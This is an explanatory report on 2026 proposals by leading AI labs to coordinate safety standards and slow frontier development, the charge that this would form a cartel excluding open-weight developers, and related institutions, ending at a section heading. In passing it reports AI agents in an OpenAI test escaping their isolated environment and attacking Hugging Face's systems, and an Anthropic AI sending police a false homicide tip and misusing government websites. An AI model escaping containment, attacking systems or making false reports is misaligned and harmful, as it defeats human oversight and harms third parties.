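# Joint governance of frontier AI by the leading labs, and the charge that it would be a cartel that excludes open-source developers

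## What the dispute is about and how it began

In September 2026 the heads of two AI companies clashed publicly over whether rival developers should agree on how fast to advance. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on the companies that build the most capable systems to coordinate on safety standards and the speed of progress. The next day Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, wrote on its blog that such plans amount to "a cartel by any other name". Amodei fears that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone can learn to understand and control them, and that a swarm of AI agents could soon do catastrophic damage. Gomez fears that a few dominant companies will use that danger to write the rules for everyone else, with competition law changed in their favour.

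Despite the cartel charge, Gomez and Amodei agree on some points. Gomez writes that AI needs guardrails and that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. On 15 September he told an investment summit in Toronto that the risks are real but that solutions will come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants "will require government support".

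Both men also have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, probably at more than a trillion dollars each, according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). A slower race may suit a company that is already near the front. Cohere has struggled to keep pace with the American leaders, Fortune (2026) reported when the company allied itself with the German firm Aleph Alpha in April, so rules that the leaders design could burden it more. These interests are a good reason to check both men's claims, but they don't make either claim false.

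### The terms

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Training determines a model's parameters, or weights, which are a very large set of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Claude is a closed model, meaning Anthropic does not publish its weights. Customers send requests to a service that Anthropic or a licensed partner runs, and Anthropic can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, posting the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. DeepSeek cannot see what people do with their copies or take them back.

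Open-source AI, in the strict sense, requires more than releasing a model's weights. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share. When the Initiative tested its definition on existing models, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, passed, but Llama 2, which Meta had advertised as open source, did not.

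Most people in this dispute say "open source" when they mean open weights. Information Age, for example, describes open-source models as ones that users can alter and run on their own hardware, which is also true of open-weights models such as R1. The difference hardly matters for arguments about misuse, because the weights are enough to run a model. It matters more when someone claims that openness lets outsiders inspect how a model was made, because they can learn little about the training data from the weights.

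A cartel is an agreement between competitors to limit competition among themselves, for instance on price, output or the introduction of new technology. Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, forbids many such agreements. The main American provision, section 1 of the Sherman Act, is worded as a ban on every agreement in restraint of trade, but *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Supreme Court reads it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Amodei wants what he calls pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier capabilities improve without stopping development. A court may find that rivals who jointly slow their products are restricting output, which is why an antitrust exemption or waiver is being discussed. It would permit agreements that the law might otherwise forbid. Amodei's wording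 is cautious. A footnote in his essay mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", and Information Age quotes him as asking for "a narrow waiver".

Regulatory capture is different from a cartel, although critics often allege both together. It means that a regulated industry shapes the rules to serve its own interest over the public's. This requires no agreement between competitors. One company can lobby alone for a licence that it can afford and a newcomer cannot, and the licence then becomes a barrier to entry.

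A company that calls for regulation may be acting in its own interest. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics*, a 2026 column in Il Foglio, notes that reported spending on federal lobbying in the United States came to $5.3 billion in 2025, one and a half times the combined cost of four of the main federal market regulators. It concludes that companies are clearly not paying for fewer rules. That goes too far, because the total does not separate lobbying for rules from lobbying against them, and a company may pay to block a rule as readily as to obtain one.

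### How the charge began in 2023

The idea of a shared speed limit for AI predates Amodei's essay by more than three years. On 22 May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short OpenAI statement on how to handle future systems far more capable than those of the day. They wanted "some degree of coordination" among the leading developers and described two ways to get it. Governments could set up a project that many of the existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to hold the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. They had in mind something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any effort above a certain level of capability or computing power.

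They also wrote that companies and open-source projects should remain free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. In the statement, the three did not mention antitrust law or explain what would happen to an open-source project that reached the threshold, though their proposal would give the inspectors the same authority over it as over any other developer.

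The cartel charge followed two weeks later, on 6 June, when the investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published what Guzman (2023) described as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen (2023) headed one part of it "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". The phrase comes from the economist Bruce Yandle and refers to American bans on alcohol, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they sold the illegal liquor. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while his bootleggers expect to make money from the regulation that this fear produces. The bootleggers stand to gain "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", shielded from new rivals, whether startups or open-source projects (Andreessen, quoted in Fudzilla, 2023).

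That is nearly the same accusation made in 2026, that favoured sellers would be protected from competition while startups and open-source developers were shut out. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarised Andreessen's remedy as letting big companies and startups build aggressively without government interference, and letting open-source AI spread without barriers. He had a stake of his own, since his firm invests in AI companies. The famous sentence gives a motive but does not show that any executive acted on it.

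On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for researching safety, sharing good practice and exchanging information with governments. Only companies that develop frontier models could join, which critics could cite as evidence of exclusion. But the Forum did not limit how fast anyone developed models, and in May 2024 it admitted Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open-weight models. So the labs have cooperated on safety without excluding a company for publishing weights. The Forum's history offers little guidance on how they would behave under an agreement to slow down.

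On 29 October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were lobbying for regulatory capture of the AI industry. He added that scientists who warned of catastrophe were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. Two days later, on the eve of the British government's AI Safety Summit, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness that LeCun also signed. The signatories granted that openly available models carry risks, but said that proprietary technology does too, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also warned that the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power.

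LeCun's post and the Mozilla statement depend on different evidence, though they are often presented together as a single protest. LeCun made a claim about what three executives were trying to do, while the Mozilla statement is about the effects of openness and could be right even if every lab chief is sincere.

### From 2023 to 2026

The question of sincerity came back in October 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed. After years of covering companies, he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also cited the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's employees are worried but still called the company's mission hypocritical,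 because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Shapira's charge is harder to answer than Sacks's because it does not depend on anyone lying. The columnist in Il Foglio later made much the same point about Amodei, describing him as both the preacher and the bootlegger in Yandle's image.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. By 2026, according to his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Open-weight rivals had also improved enough that *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, described open-source models as perhaps the greatest long-term competitive challenge to closed-model companies. In July 2026, some 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their isolated environment,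 and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has acknowledged similar, less severe incidents of its own.

The proposal for a coordinated slowdown came slightly before the Hugging Face attack. On 29 June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examined whether antitrust law might prevent the coordinated and verified pause that Anthropic had recently suggested. The attack gave Amodei one of his two reasons for acting in September. His other reason, that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, predated the attack.

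Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of Amodei's proposal within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Opponents had different objections, which the word "cartel" alone does not distinguish. President Trump called the warnings "hoaxes", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called them irresponsible and not grounded in science, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Gomez takes the danger seriously but objects to the remedy. Some of the lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies in PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* seem to share this view. They asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

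### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The dispute involves three separate questions: whether competing labs may coordinate, who writes the rules, and whether a developer may publish the weights of a highly capable model.

Whether labs may coordinate depends a good deal on what they would agree to do. Exchanging safety research is very different from setting a joint limit on capability. Some of Amodei's plan needs no agreement between rivals. Holland & Knight note that a lab can admit outside evaluators on its own. Altman said on 14 September that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

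Gomez cares most about who writes the rules, and refusing the waiver would not settle that. Congress could limit the pace of every frontier developer without any pact between competitors, and Amodei would apparently prefer this. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he calls regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", because it also reaches those who will not cooperate voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined such legislation in November. A statute would not be a cartel, but it could still favour established firms if they supplied most of the expertise behind it. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, an American antitrust enforcer, said that the companies were asking for both barriers to entry and an exemption, and that the combination should make everyone "deeply suspicious".

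The American Conservative notes that Amodei's September essay does not mention open-source models. The fear that pacing would shut them out is therefore a forecast about how the rules would work in practice or what the labs will ask for next. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, made the forecast outright in a speech reported by Information Age, telling his audience that OpenAI and Anthropic would one day tell them open-source models are "actually not good".

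An agreement between labs would not by itself make that forecast come true. If three closed labs only promised one another to slow down, they might form a cartel in the strict sense, but developers of open-weight models would face no new restriction and would gain time to catch up. Excluding those developers would require a rule that also binds them, such as a licence they cannot obtain or a ban on publishing weights above some level of capability.

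## What the leading labs have proposed to do together

"Coordination" between AI labs can mean anything from a phone call about a security breach to a law that forbids a training run. The proposals of 2026 are easier to compare when sorted into five forms of joint governance, from the least to the most restrictive for a lab.

Sharing information about incidents restricts a lab the least. If a lab's AI agents break out of a test, for example, the lab tells its rivals or a government agency what went wrong so that others can check for the same fault. The lab gives up some privacy but doesn't have to withhold any products. Under common tests, labs all measure the same things, such as how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon, but each lab still decides what to do about a bad result. Common thresholds for withholding a release remove that choice, because the labs agree in advance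 which results will keep a model off the market.

Agreed limits on pace go further, since they restrict what a lab may develop even if it never sells the result. For example, labs might set a minimum wait between generations of models or a cap on the computing power used in training. The last form is rules enforced by government. These overlap with the other forms, because a government can require incident reports or tests as well as a slowdown. They can also be less burdensome, since a legal duty to report incidents demands less of a lab than a voluntary year without training. They still belong at the top of the scale because a lab can't opt out of a law as it can a voluntary agreement.

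The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed a scheme that combines several of these forms. Lawfare described it as the most developed proposal for a pause. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models once they hear of the failure. Work resumes when the danger has been dealt with and the models meet safety thresholds known in advance. The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the labs commit to stopping.

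### Amodei's September plan

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from an open letter of 28 July 2026. In it, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown of automated AI development. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Less than seven weeks later, Amodei went further and proposed that the labs slow down.

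Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. The first is to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access inside a lab. He gives the example of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether models are behaving as intended. They would examine training as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Any later agreement to slow down would depend on them, because rivals have no other good way to know whether a lab is complying.

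The Argentine news site Infobae reported that evaluators would get desks, access badges, company computers and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Giving evaluators this access was the only part of the plan that Anthropic promised to carry out alone. Infobae objected that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down, which was a fair description of the situation in September.

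OpenAI made the same commitment. By the end of November, both companies were letting evaluators in, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither was giving them the full access it had promised. He said such access is expensive and awkward because even a well-meaning lab has trade secrets to protect.

Evaluators' funding also raises questions about their independence. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine pointed out that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. None of this shows that an evaluator has softened a finding. But a firm that earns an average of $200 million a year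 from a client has a reason to avoid upsetting it, and the right to publish only partly solves this problem.

Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would together establish common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The standards could be no more than shared tests, but the limit on progress is the main reason for seeking an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (October 2026).

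Under Amodei's plan, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. It is less clear what the labs would limit. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei concedes that companies may be able to game limits on inputs such as computing power. To limit capability instead, the labs would have to agree on how to measure it.

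Amodei confines this step to democratic countries, which leaves out DeepSeek and the other Chinese companies that publish open-weight models. They would be excluded for their location rather than for publishing weights, but much of the open-weight competition would still have no say and no obligation to slow down.

The last step involves China, and Amodei describes four possible levels of agreement. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and the highest is a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of AI. He compares this to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles. According to Infobae, he considers the speed limit barely possible.

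The New Indian Express found a serious weakness in the comparison. Satellites can count missiles, but from the outside a data centre training its own successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. The newspaper cited the 1963 test ban treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because nobody could detect underground tests from a distance. Amodei could reply that embedded evaluators could check what the data centres are doing. That might work in San Francisco, but China would also have to admit the evaluators.

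He also wants the United States to widen its lead over China while it slows down, through controls on chip exports, tighter security, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A larger lead would make a slowdown less risky for the Americans, but it would also give Beijing less reason to join one.

### What changed in November

On 30 November, a few days after Anthropic sold shares to the public, Amodei published his second essay. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts the company's valuation in that sale at about $1.5 trillion. The essay outlines five principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic had begun to do without waiting for a law.

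The principle on risk assessment would require a company to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not just before selling it. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive material with independent evaluators or regulators. Mowshowitz supports the requirement but suspects that companies could easily game it. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law, SB 53, and kept another that it actually follows.

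Testing would also become compulsory. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, among others. Hot Air, which is hostile to the plan, reports that the government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, subject to a defined administrative process. This goes well beyond shared tests, because a regulator would decide what happens after a model fails.

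Another principle would make the embedded evaluators a legal requirement. The remaining two deal with pace. One would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the loop of AI building AI from running away and give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. The last would set safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

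The most important change to the coordination proposal is who would coordinate. In September, Amodei's middle step was for frontier companies to coordinate with one another, with government support where the law got in the way. In November, Amodei restated it as one in which "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI". Governments can set rules by law without a pact between the companies, so this answers part of the cartel charge, but if anything it makes Gomez's question about who writes the rules more pressing.

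Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to pass stricter safety rules in most areas. A company that complied with it could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. Both details count against the view that he is simply seeking rules to suit Anthropic, because a single national rulebook and protection from lawsuits are among the things a large company would most want from regulation. The other requirements could still burden a newcomer more than a large company.

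None of the five principles is devoted to open-weight models. A frontier developer would apparently face the same duties whether or not it published its weights, although some of the duties are poorly suited to developers that publish them. For example, the tests would include attempts to get past a company's protection of its weights, which makes little sense if the company is about to post them online. A regulator with the power to block releases could also block an open-weight release even without a rule against open weights. In the summer Anthropic had stated that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". That is compatible with the November outline, but it leaves open what an open-weight developer would have to do to get permission.

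Anthropic's voluntary measures are more modest than the law Amodei wants, but they go further than what he offered in September. A newly trained model that advances the frontier may not work on research into future models for 14 days, except on safety. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes for everyone. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic would use the time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse.

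Infobae's complaint that Anthropic had agreed only to be watched no longer holds. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up, because they don't know whether it would otherwise have been ready to start in November. An embedded evaluator with proper access could find out.

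Some people thought the essay asked for far too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do so. Amodei rejects a pause or ban as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

### A regulator on the model of FINRA

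In July 2026, Demis Hassabis called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA is a private, non-profit body that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its money comes mainly from member fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA. The Commission must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA's members elect part of its board, including three seats reserved for small firms.

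The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, so the industry does not make the final decisions, even though people call the arrangement self-regulation. A copy of FINRA without the Commission would be a club whose members test one another's products. Hassabis wrote that funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because the organisation would have to attract first-rate engineers and pay for the computing power that large tests use. That is reasonable, given how much the labs pay their own staff, but it also means that the companies being examined would finance their examiner, as brokers finance FINRA.

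On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of this idea. The AFP report in The Straits Times names only those three companies. It names no supervisor and gives no budget beyond Hassabis's remark about industry funding. It also doesn't explain whether a model that failed a test would be kept off the market, or whether a small company or an open-weight developer could join on the same terms. Until the companies settle these matters, nobody can say whether the body would only run common tests or also set thresholds for release. Gomez had made his cartel charge two days before the announcement, and a body with three large founders and no published rules did little to ease that suspicion.

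Google has described its own proposed institution in much more detail. Its policy paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO) that industry would fund and government would supervise. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements before releasing a "significantly more capable" model. Google contrasts this certification with letting officials block a release at their discretion. Established audit firms would audit each company once a year, at first checking mainly whether it had followed its own stated process. Companies would have three procedural protections during the audit.

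FARO addresses supervision, which the three-company announcement left open, but it would require less of the labs than Hassabis proposed in July. He wanted an outside organisation to test the models. Under FARO, the developer certifies itself, and a company with a poor process could pass an audit of whether it followed that process. The paper's trigger for certification may help smaller developers. If "significantly more capable" means more capable than anything already on the market, a company that is only catching up would have nothing to certify. If it means more capable than the company's own last model, a newcomer could have to certify each new model. Google also joined a statement in July endorsing open-weight models, which suggests that it does not intend FARO as a way to suppress them, though a provision in the plan would be a stronger assurance.

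Besides backing a standards body with Anthropic and Google, OpenAI wants the government to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal office, as the central testing body. It has not said whether the Center should be able to stop a release. Without a national law, it would like the states to pass matching laws that require independent audits, incident reports and a public safety framework. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* states the aim that democratic governments, "not solely" the frontier labs, make the critical decisions. That aim is somewhat at odds with a standards body that three labs are designing themselves, unless they plan to hand it over or put it under a public supervisor.

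Microsoft's position is older and in some ways stricter. In 2023 it proposed a new regulator that would license the deployment of highly capable models and the data centres that train them. Developers would give advance notice of large training runs. Pielemeier and colleagues credit Microsoft with acknowledging an unresolved tension between security and openness, which most of the later proposals don't mention.

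### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the matter, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei thinks the Accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

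The Accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Its reported terms don't limit what the companies may develop or how fast. Each company makes promises about how it will govern itself, so the Accord resembles a shared code of conduct more than a restriction of output. Two of its signatories, Meta and Nvidia, publish open-weight models, and none of the reported commitments depends on keeping weights secret. But neither Cohere nor any small developer signed.

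Three weeks later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, described the signatories as working on different versions of self-regulation, outside formal government monitoring. The government was still involved, however. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had set up after the Accord, then said it was "not optional" for companies to report security incidents and repair any harm.

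It is unclear what would happen to a company that refused, but the administration has shown that it can act without a new statute. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). A lab may well prefer written rules to such interventions, which is a commercial reason, unrelated to keeping competitors out, for wanting legislation.

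### Who dissents, and where the plans stood in December

Meta is the most important dissenter among the leading developers. In his essay *The Future Is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg rejects the idea that anyone should review a model before its release. He argues that a delay of even a month could cost the United States its lead. Instead, he proposes that companies give the government technical staff and partly trained models during training. Pielemeier and colleagues found that the essay doesn't mention external audits and says little about transparency, but Meta was the only one of the five companies they studied to call explicitly for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents.

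The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Meta signed the Accord, which includes an external auditor, and Zuckerberg would give officials access to a model earlier than a test just before release would. But he will not accept officials or competitors having the power to make Meta wait. His argument about the month is weak as it stands. By Amodei's estimate, American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a single month's delay would shrink the lead without ending it. A month's delay for every model would be more serious, especially if Chinese developers did not also wait.

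Nvidia also dissents. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected to talk of a slowdown two days before Amodei's first essay appeared. A slowdown might reduce demand for the chips Nvidia sells. Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Parekh wrote that day that Huang and Amodei had been on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI.

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported Amodei's first essay in September, but their support has not led to restraint. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. This broke no promise, because there is no agreement on pace. Anthropic delayed on its own, and there is no sign yet that the essay's supporters will do the same.

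None of the new institutions had clear authority over the labs as the year ended. In October the companies were still working out their versions of self-regulation, and in November FARO was still a proposal. The Accord was in place but had no legal force. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. An AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

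Wiblin thinks some narrower measures might get that much support, including mandatory incident reporting to Congress, protection for whistleblowers, and a duty to secure model weights against theft. If he is right, the law will probably start with milder measures such as incident reporting, and the limits on pace that prompted the cartel charge will have to wait or remain voluntary.

Most of these plans do not address open-weight developers. Amodei's September essay does not mention them, and his November outline has no principle about them. AFP's report on the Hassabis plan and the three-company body describes no provision for them, and the reported terms of the Accord include none. Google and Anthropic have both discussed open weights, but in separate statements. Only Microsoft's 2023 blueprint addresses openness as a problem. The statement that started the argument, by OpenAI's founders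 that same year, explicitly exempted open-source projects below a capability threshold. Most of the newer proposals are less explicit on this point. The table shows how each proposal fits the five forms. A dash marks an element that does not appear in the proposal as quoted or reported.

| Proposal | Incident information | Common tests | Release thresholds | Limits on pace | Government enforcement | Open-weight developers |
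|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | Embedded evaluators report incidents | Evaluators assess models and training | Common safety standards | Yes, among labs in democracies, then with China | Preferred | Silent |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Public disclosure of serious incidents | Compulsory | Government may block release or training | Wait of 60 to 90 days; safety thresholds before further advances | Yes | No principle about them |
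| Hassabis, July 2026 | – | Before release | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google standards body | – | Planned | Undecided | – | – | – |
| Google's FARO | – | Annual audits | Developer certifies its own model | – | Supervision, but no discretionary block | Endorsed in a separate statement |
| OpenAI's own policy | Reports required by state laws | Independent audits and a federal testing centre | Not addressed | – | State laws, then a national standard | – |
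| Microsoft, 2023 | – | Tied to a licence | Licence to deploy | – | Yes, including licences for data centres | Acknowledges a tension with security |
| White House Accord | Demanded later by the White House | External auditor | – | – | None | – |
| Meta | Cooperation with law enforcement | Government sees partly trained models | Rejects review before release | Opposes delay | – | – |

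## Why supporters say no lab can slow down alone

When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, its rivals gave no sign of following. Supporters of coordination would expect this, because they argue that each lab has good reason to hurry even if its leaders would prefer a slower race. They conclude that a lasting slowdown needs a commitment that binds all the labs.

Supporters argue that the faster labs develop AI, the less time they have to understand one model before they build the next. If a lab loses control of a model, the damage could reach its rivals and people who have never used its products. A lab that speeds up bears only part of that danger, but if it gets ahead, it keeps most of the gain in customers, investment and better tools for building the next model. All the labs therefore speed up, though each would prefer that none did. A lab that slows down alone loses business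 and still faces the danger from the others.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the labs as facing what game theory calls a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, three labs start at zero points, and each can hold back or speed up. A lab that speeds up takes 5 points from each of its two rivals, so it gains 10. It also adds to the shared risk, which lowers every lab's score by 5, including its own. Speeding up therefore leaves the lab 5 points better off and each rival 10 points worse off.

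| Rivals that speed up | Lab's result if it holds back | Lab's result if it speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| One | −10 | −5 |
| Two | −20 | −15 |

A lab does better by 5 if it speeds up, whatever its rivals do. So all three speed up, and each ends at minus 15. Each lab wins 10 in business from the others and loses 10 to them, which leaves only the harm. If all three promised to hold back and did so, each would end at zero. But any one of them could then gain 5 by breaking the promise, so they would need a way to catch cheats and a penalty of more than 5.

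The dilemma disappears if the numbers change enough. If speeding up did 12 of harm to each lab instead of 5, a lab would lose more than the 10 it gained, and all three would hold back without any agreement. If a lab expected no harm, it would have no reason to sign. The argument for a joint commitment therefore holds only if each lab expects its own speeding up to do it some harm, but less than it gains.

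If a fourth developer stays outside the agreement and speeds up, it takes 5 from each of the three members and adds 5 of harm to everyone. It ends 10 ahead, and each member ends 10 behind. The members still do better by holding back than by joining a four-way race, which would leave each developer at minus 20. But stopping the outsider is now worth up to 10 to each of them. They are also more tempted to cheat, since a member that speeds up can take business from three rivals and come out 10 ahead instead of 5.

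Half of each member's loss comes from the added risk, and the other half is business it would lose even if the outsider's model were perfectly safe. Holding the outsider to the same pace would bring everyone back to zero, while shutting it out of the market would also remove the risk but leave the members its customers. So an agreement that labs make for good reasons can still give them a motive to bind or block a newcomer, and their demand for such a rule doesn't by itself show whether they are responding to danger or lost business.

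The outsider could well be an open-weight developer. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance in the summer of 2026, with weights anyone could download.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Lab employees made much the same argument in their July letter, writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the government to help build the tools for slowing down, but did not ask any lab to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said they "don't want a pause", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

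Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, showed 1,134 signatories on the day the letter appeared, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quoted an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff. He noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

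Some signatories shared the critics' worries. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, wrote that many proposals for a slowdown put control of AI in a few hands. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI said he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture". Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger.

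The letter is good evidence that many people inside the labs, including several chief scientists, feel the pressure. It is weaker evidence that the pressure makes a slowdown impossible, because the signatories were self-selected and nearly half came from the company that has argued hardest for pacing.

### How much of the speed comes from the race

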